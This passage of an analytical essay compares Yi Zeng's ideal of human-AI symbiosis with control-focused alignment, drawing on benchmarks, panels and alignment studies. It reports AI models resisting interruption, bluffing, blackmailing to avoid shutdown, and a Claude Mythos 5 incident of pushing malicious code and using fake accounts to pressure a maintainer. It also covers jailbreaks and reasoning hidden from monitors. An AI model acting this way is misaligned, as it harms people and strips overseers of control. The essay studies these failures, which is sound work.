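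### Does empathy produce cooperation?

Researchers outside Zeng's groups have tested whether concern for others makes agents cooperate. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) had pairs of simulated agents play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

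A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight an agent gives to its partner's points instead of its own. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice in a single round once λ exceeds (1 + *p*)/5, where *p* is the chance that the partner cooperates. The threshold is 0.2 if the partner is sure to defect and 0.4 if the partner is sure to cooperate. It is higher for a cooperative partner because defecting against one earns more points.

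In the simulations, pairs with equal concern began to cooperate in most rounds at a λ of about 0.4, and in more than 80 percent by 0.5. Agents that learned to predict their partners but had a λ of 0 did not cooperate. This supports Zeng's view that theory of mind is not enough and that an AI must also care about the people it understands.

An agent that cared about its partner (λ = 0.6) kept cooperating with one that did not care back (λ = 0), and ended up 5 points behind in every round. Predicting its partner better could not help, because its level of concern was fixed. In a symbiotic society, humans who cared about an AI that modelled them without caring about them would be in the same position. They would need a way to withdraw their trust, which is a good argument for keeping external oversight alongside empathy.

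Albarracin and colleagues set the level of concern by hand, much as Tong and colleagues did, so neither experiment shows empathy arising by itself. Wyrick (2025) looked for something closer to spontaneous empathy in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath. Mirror neurons are brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing. Wyrick trained small networks on a cooperative game called Frog and Toad and found that some developed patterns like these, shared between self and other, which supported cooperation.

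The size of the network mattered. Wyrick argues that a network with too much spare capacity can memorise individual situations instead of forming patterns it can reuse. If so, this kind of empathy might not appear automatically in larger models, though a richer environment would also give them more to generalise from.

Wyrick also points out that affective empathy can lead humans to favour their own group. This problem is particularly awkward for Zeng, because a society with nine forms of life needs empathy that extends across them, and an AI that felt most for beings like itself would feel most for other AIs.

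### ForesightSafety Bench

The groups' work on language models includes *ForesightSafety Bench*, a large safety test that Tong, Zhao and colleagues released in February 2026. It organises AI risks into 20 pillars and 94 narrower dimensions. Seven pillars cover basic safety, such as privacy, illegal uses and whether an agent stops when told to. Five cover science, robots, social behaviour, the environment and catastrophic risks, and eight cover industries such as finance and healthcare.

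The researchers tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The newest dated from early 2026, so the scores apply to an older generation of AI. For several pillars they also used five jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, often by having it play a role.

Most models refused nearly all the ordinary harmful requests in the basic content tests but did much worse on newer kinds of risk. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro failed every test of whether an agent obeys an interruption, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2 percent. In the social tests, most models used feints or bluffs in at least 75 percent of the scenarios designed to elicit them.

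No model was safest at everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best average on catastrophic risks, with unsafe answers in about 12 percent of cases, but it was the worst at refusing dangerous instructions for robots, accepting 69 percent of them. GPT-5.2 accepted only 9 percent. A single overall ranking would hide this difference and lead someone to choose the wrong model for a household robot.

Tong and colleagues also argue that improving a model's reasoning can make it less safe. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version specialised for long reasoning. Under jailbreaks, it gave harmful answers in 45 percent of the basic content tests, compared with 10 percent for the standard version. But Speciale did better on catastrophic risks, at 37 percent compared with 56 percent. Mixed results from one pair of models are weak evidence for a general trade-off.

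The scoring also has weaknesses. GPT-4o judged the answers in many of the tests and was also one of the models tested, so it graded some of its own answers. The benchmark tests oversight with a set of very hard science questions, which a model can fail through ignorance without misleading a supervisor.

### Where ecology enters

The environmental pillar most clearly reflects Zeng's ecological concerns. It covers pollution, dishonest recycling, overuse of resources, encroachment on habitats, loss of biodiversity and bad environmental decisions. It also covers AI's use of energy and water, including arguments that justify expanding computing power without limit. The 2023 principles have no rule for choosing between expanding AI and preserving a wetland, so it is useful to know which a model would recommend.

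Without jailbreaks, most models gave almost no harmful environmental advice. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was the main exception, failing 11 percent of the tests overall and half of those on overusing resources. With jailbreaks, its overall failure rate rose to 59 percent. Llama 3.3 reached 32 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 27 percent, while four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, gave no harmful advice.

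Some models did better under attack than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 5 percent to about 1 percent. The jailbreaks came from a public collection, so developers may have trained their models to recognise them. An attacker with new methods would probably do more damage.

These tests measure what a model advises when someone asks, but not how much electricity it uses or whether it would protect a forest that nobody mentioned.

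### Does AI mirror human conduct?

Zeng believes that AI picks up both good and evil from human data. A stronger version of this idea is that every type of AI threat has a counterpart in human behaviour. If that were true, people could learn a great deal about AI risk by studying themselves, and improving human conduct would be part of the solution.

Many of the benchmark's categories have counterparts in human behavior. People lie, flatter, bluff and manipulate one another. They also hide their abilities when doing so benefits them, and students who study only for the test are doing something like reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing the real task.

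Other categories fit less well. A self-replicating AI might copy itself, memories included, onto another computer. People have children, but they can't copy themselves this way. An AI that resists being switched off may resemble a person who fears death, but it could resist simply because it can't finish its task once it is off. That reason would apply even if its training data contained nothing about humans.

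The benchmark does not test the claim, because Tong and colleagues did not give the same scenarios to people or trace a model's bad behaviour to particular training data. They also drew on game theory and social psychology when writing their original test cases, so some of the resemblance to human behaviour came from the test design. For a proper test, researchers might remove examples of a behaviour such as bluffing from the training data and check whether the model still did it.

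### Which research needs the symbiosis ideal?

A safety group that wanted only obedient tools could have built most of *ForesightSafety Bench*. Even its environmental pillar would suit a government that cared about clean water only because people drink it. The benchmark counts resisting shutdown as a failure, whereas the 2023 principles state that AGI and superintelligence need to protect their existence. Zeng can accept both because he considers today's models lifeless, but he would have to rewrite the shutdown tests for an AI he considered alive.

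The vat experiment is also less ecocentric than it may look. Tong and colleagues adapted the penalty from general research on avoiding side effects, and it measures only what the agent itself can no longer reach. A forest would matter to the agent only if losing it removed some of the agent's options. Tong and colleagues also describe putting human life before property as a "human centered" requirement.

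The research on self-perception and pain depends more on Zeng's philosophy. A company that wants a better tool has little reason to give it a sense of self. But someone could reject the symbiotic society and still support this research, if they agreed with Zeng that an AI needs a self to understand harm.

The human half of super co-alignment is the part that depends most on the ideal, and neither the vat experiment nor the benchmark covers it. Researchers could have people and an AI discuss a moral disagreement, such as whether to raise animals for meat, and record who changed their mind and whether they still agreed with the change months later. They would also need a way to distinguish persuasion by the AI from manipulation, which *ForesightSafety Bench* counts as a failure.

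## Where Zeng and control-focused researchers agree and disagree

Control-focused alignment prioritizes the human ability to direct, correct and stop AI systems. The best argument for it is that nobody can yet check what values an advanced AI has. If developers get those values wrong, being able to correct the AI lets them fix a mistake that might otherwise be permanent.

David Krueger argued along these lines at the Washington panel that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in April 2026. He said researchers do not know how to reliably give AI agents the intended goals, and could not tell whether they had succeeded, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. At a recent workshop on the problem, he asked who thought they had solved it, and nobody raised a hand. He also described a Meta researcher who asked an AI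 to tidy an inbox. The AI began deleting every email and ignored repeated orders to stop.

Max Tegmark added an older argument from the researcher Steve Omohundro that a capable AI with almost any goal will try to avoid an early shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. An AI whose only goal was to cure disease would have the same reason to resist. Good motives alone would therefore not make an AI easy to switch off, which is a problem for anyone who relies on good motives, including Zeng.

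This argument for control depends on humans being unable to check an AI's motives, so it would weaken if they learned how. It does not require humans to keep control forever, and it is compatible with trying to give AI good motives.

### Other work on motives and symbiosis

Western researchers do try to shape an AI's motives as well as control it. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) sketches how developers might shape an AI's motives so that it would not go rogue even when it could succeed, and treats limiting its options as a separate task. *Alignment*, a page about the alignment team at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, lists work on the model's ideal persona alongside testing and oversight.

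The co-alignment paper discusses several such methods, including "assistance games", in which the AI is unsure what people want and works it out by cooperating with them. Zeng and colleagues object that people still supply all the feedback and set the guidelines, so the AI never comes to recognise the values for itself. The dispute is therefore more about whether an AI should help to choose the values behind its motives than about whether motives matter.

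Others in Asia share parts of Zeng's view. In Japan, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (Yamakawa, 2025) warns that one-sided control may stop working as AI becomes more general and autonomous, and calls for "equal coexistence with AI". Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, was an early signatory. One reader objected that equal coexistence with superintelligence would itself require solving alignment or control, since otherwise the AI would eventually do something catastrophic. Another replied that the manifesto is partly about what humans could still preserve if control failed. This makes it useful as a backup plan, but it does not replace control.

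In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the Chinese philosopher Xia (2025) proposes "value symbiosis". Xia argues that much of what people value is unwritten know-how, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift. A machine might need a vulnerable body to grasp it, because only a being that can be harmed has to distinguish what is good for it from what is bad. But such a machine would also develop its own values, which might be hostile to humans.

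Xia proposes designing for mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Machines could occupy places that people don't want, such as deserts, and rely on people for electricity. Zeng wants humans and AI to shape values together, whereas Xia expects many human and machine communities to keep different values and recognise one another's. Xia also advises keeping a superintelligence no more versatile than humans so that it continues to need them. That dependence is a form of control, and by Zeng's definition a less versatile AI would not be a superintelligence.

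### Four red lines

Zeng is much closer to the control-focused researchers when he writes about catastrophe. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues contrast "constructive" thinking about advanced AI, which starts from trust and works towards symbiosis, with "preventive" thinking, which presumes distrust and sets limits in advance. They class the 2023 symbiosis principles as constructive and want red lines as a backstop in case an AI's internal values fail.

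They divide a disaster into three stages: something triggers a failure, the AI starts to harm people, and the harm spreads until it threatens human existence. People can block likely triggers, react quickly to failures, or slow the spread. From this they derive four red lines:

- AI must not be able to bypass or mislead human oversight.
- AI must not help anyone carry out actions against masses of people, such as mass surveillance or manipulation, without consent.
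- AI must not change the rules for running infrastructure or managing the environment unless human operators authorise it.
- AI must not independently research technologies that seriously endanger humanity or bring it no clear benefit.

The content overlaps heavily with a statement by Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that they met in Beijing and called for a ban on AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. Zeng and colleagues consider that list "somewhat ad hoc", but they fit every item on it into their own scheme, which adds only a rule about mass actions.

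The four red lines are stricter than Zeng's other work suggests. The first forbids an AI from misleading its overseers or even being able to. A superintelligence with a good theory of mind would almost certainly have that ability, so the rule, read literally, bans the kind of AI Zeng hopes to live with. The fourth makes benefit to humanity the standard for research, which would stop a living AI from doing research only for its own sake.

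Zeng also backed the 2025 call to halt superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark leads, organised the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered it on 22 October. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. Zeng told Sanders that there was still no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough, and no practical way to do it, and that the world was not ready for it.

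The word "controllably" in the statement may matter later. A superintelligence that shared authority with humans might be safe without being fully under their control, and safety alone would not be enough to lift the ban.

### The Sanders panel

The panel met in the evening in Washington, which was seven the next morning in Beijing. Pekingnology dates it to Friday 30 April, but 30 April was a Thursday. Given the time difference, the panel could have met on the evening of either 29 or 30 April in Washington.

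Krueger said that if companies built superintelligence with today's methods, people would struggle to stay relevant, then to keep power over the future, and finally to get the resources they need to live. He compared this to the many species humans have driven to extinction by destroying their habitats for some project.

Zeng "respectfully" disagreed. He concluded from the same comparison that people could become more humane towards other animals and so teach AI to be "super altruistic". He hoped that human values would improve as humans and AI evolved together.

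Krueger and Zeng were partly answering different questions. Krueger was predicting what would happen if people carried on as they are, while Zeng was describing what people could achieve by changing course. Zeng also said that current AI may be badly designed. In reply, Krueger agreed that the future with AI could be great but said that society needed more time.

Habitat loss is a harder example for Zeng than cruelty. People who love animals still build roads through forests because they want the roads more. An AI's altruism would have to be strong enough to outweigh the AI's other goals when they conflicted.

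Tegmark's disagreement with Zeng is more fundamental, and better safety techniques would not resolve it. Tegmark wants humans to use their present position to stay in charge, and to build narrow, controllable AI that can cure diseases and lift people out of poverty. Zeng asked whether humans should stay at the top of the pyramid at all.

Zeng also told the panel that a mathematical proof of complete safety may be impossible, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Their results show that no single method can answer certain kinds of questions for every program, but they don't rule out proving that a particular program has a particular property. Zeng's practical advice, to make AI as safe as possible before going further, does not depend on the mathematics.

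### Does greater intelligence bring greater altruism?

Zeng does not think intelligence is enough to make an AI good, and he told the panel that superintelligence could also be "super evil". But the co-alignment paper comes closer to the view that intelligence is enough, because it assumes a superintelligence would be willing to replace human-centred values with better ones.

The standard objection is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the thesis that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips turns all available resources into them. Xia replies that such an AI is not intelligent enough, because it has missed what its makers obviously meant. That fairly describes a limited AI, but Xia accepts that a superintelligence could fully understand what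 its makers meant and not care.

The thesis concerns what is possible, so Zeng could accept it and still expect well-designed AI to become altruistic. It conflicts more directly with his use of Wang Yangming. If real moral knowledge includes acting on it, an AI that truly knew good from evil would do good. But an AI without moral knowledge in Wang's sense could still outperform humans at science, strategy and persuasion, and it would be just as dangerous.

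Understanding other people doesn't guarantee safety either, since an AI can also use theory of mind to deceive them. Zeng and colleagues cite a study in which language models created false beliefs in other agents.

Recent models don't show a simple trend. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that OpenAI's newer model made unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than two of its predecessors. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. Companies change their training methods between models, so neither comparison isolates the effect of intelligence.

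A better experiment would train a series of models that differ only in size and measure how much each gives up to help others. If altruism did not rise with ability, that would be evidence against a natural link between the two. No such experiment could refute the orthogonality thesis, because finding many kind AIs would not show that an unkind one is impossible.

### Can developers train good motives reliably?

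*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the most encouraging evidence. Earlier research found that AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three such tests.

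| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

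In the advice, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only helped, yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the test. It also led to better behaviour in a separate, broader audit. Training on cases like the test can produce good scores while leaving other misbehaviour in place. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

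Explaining to Claude why an action was right worked better than just demonstrating the action, much as Zeng would expect. Kutasov and colleagues also suspect that Claude learned some of its bad behaviour from science fiction, which fits Zeng's view of AI as a mirror of human data. But they improved the model with stories written by an AI, without people having to become kinder first and without giving the model a sense of self.

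Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw a hint of this when Claude misbehaved more in scenarios that gave the AI a different name.

An incident in July 2026 raised the further problem that a model may not act on what it says. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) explains in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos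 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

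Wang Yangming would say that a person who behaved like this did not yet know right from wrong, and Zeng could say the same of the model. A control-focused researcher would conclude that nobody should trust a model's statements about its values. Both can be right, and the researcher's conclusion would also apply to an AI that Zeng's engineers had trained to talk about empathy.

Developers do best with faults they can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes reductions in ten such faults, including deception and flattery, and the improvements carried over to new tests and larger models. Motives that no test reveals are a harder problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried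 about future ones.

Checking may be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. This threatens the case for control as well as Zeng's plan, because overseers can't correct what they don't notice. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

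Researchers could test such tools by training some models to have a hidden harmful goal and asking a separate team to identify them. Repeated success with increasingly capable models would be strong evidence that people can check an AI's motives. It would still not be conclusive for superintelligence, which might behave well until it had a real chance to take power, because researchers can't safely create that situation as a test.

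### Should AI help choose values before people can check its motives?

AI already plays a small part in shaping AI values. For the advice experiment, Claude drafted the conversations and rewrote its own answers to fit the constitution. The misbehaviour rate was about 1 percent with this rewriting and 19 percent without it. But Claude was helping to apply values that people at Anthropic had chosen.

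Zeng wants a superintelligence to help choose them, and it matters whether it would give advice or have a vote. If an AI argued that a dam would wipe out a species of fish, people could check the claim and then decide. A vote would count even if nobody had checked the reasons for it. A control-focused researcher could therefore accept an AI's advice without giving it a vote, though advice also becomes risky once an AI can persuade people of things they can't check.

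Zeng would have humans and AI make values jointly once the AI reaches AGI or superintelligence. This condition tests ability, so a superintelligence with terrible motives would meet it. Zeng would remove much of his disagreement with control-focused researchers if he also required people to have verified the AI's motives. His red lines and his support for the ban on superintelligence are already steps toward such a requirement.

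Waiting also has drawbacks. If reliable checks never arrive, humans might rule indefinitely over AIs that deserved a say, and other species would still depend on human priorities. A control-focused researcher can reply that humans could share power later, but might never get it back if they shared it too early. That is a strong reason to wait, although waiting would not help an animal or a living AI that dies in the meantime.

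Evidence could show how often the checks fail, but not how much risk humans should accept for the sake of other beings. Someone who counts only human interests would want to be almost certain that the checks work before giving an AI a vote, while someone who thinks that animals and living AI matter in their own right has a reason to accept more risk. Even if the checks were perfect, Tegmark could still want humans to stay in charge, and Zeng could want them to share power.
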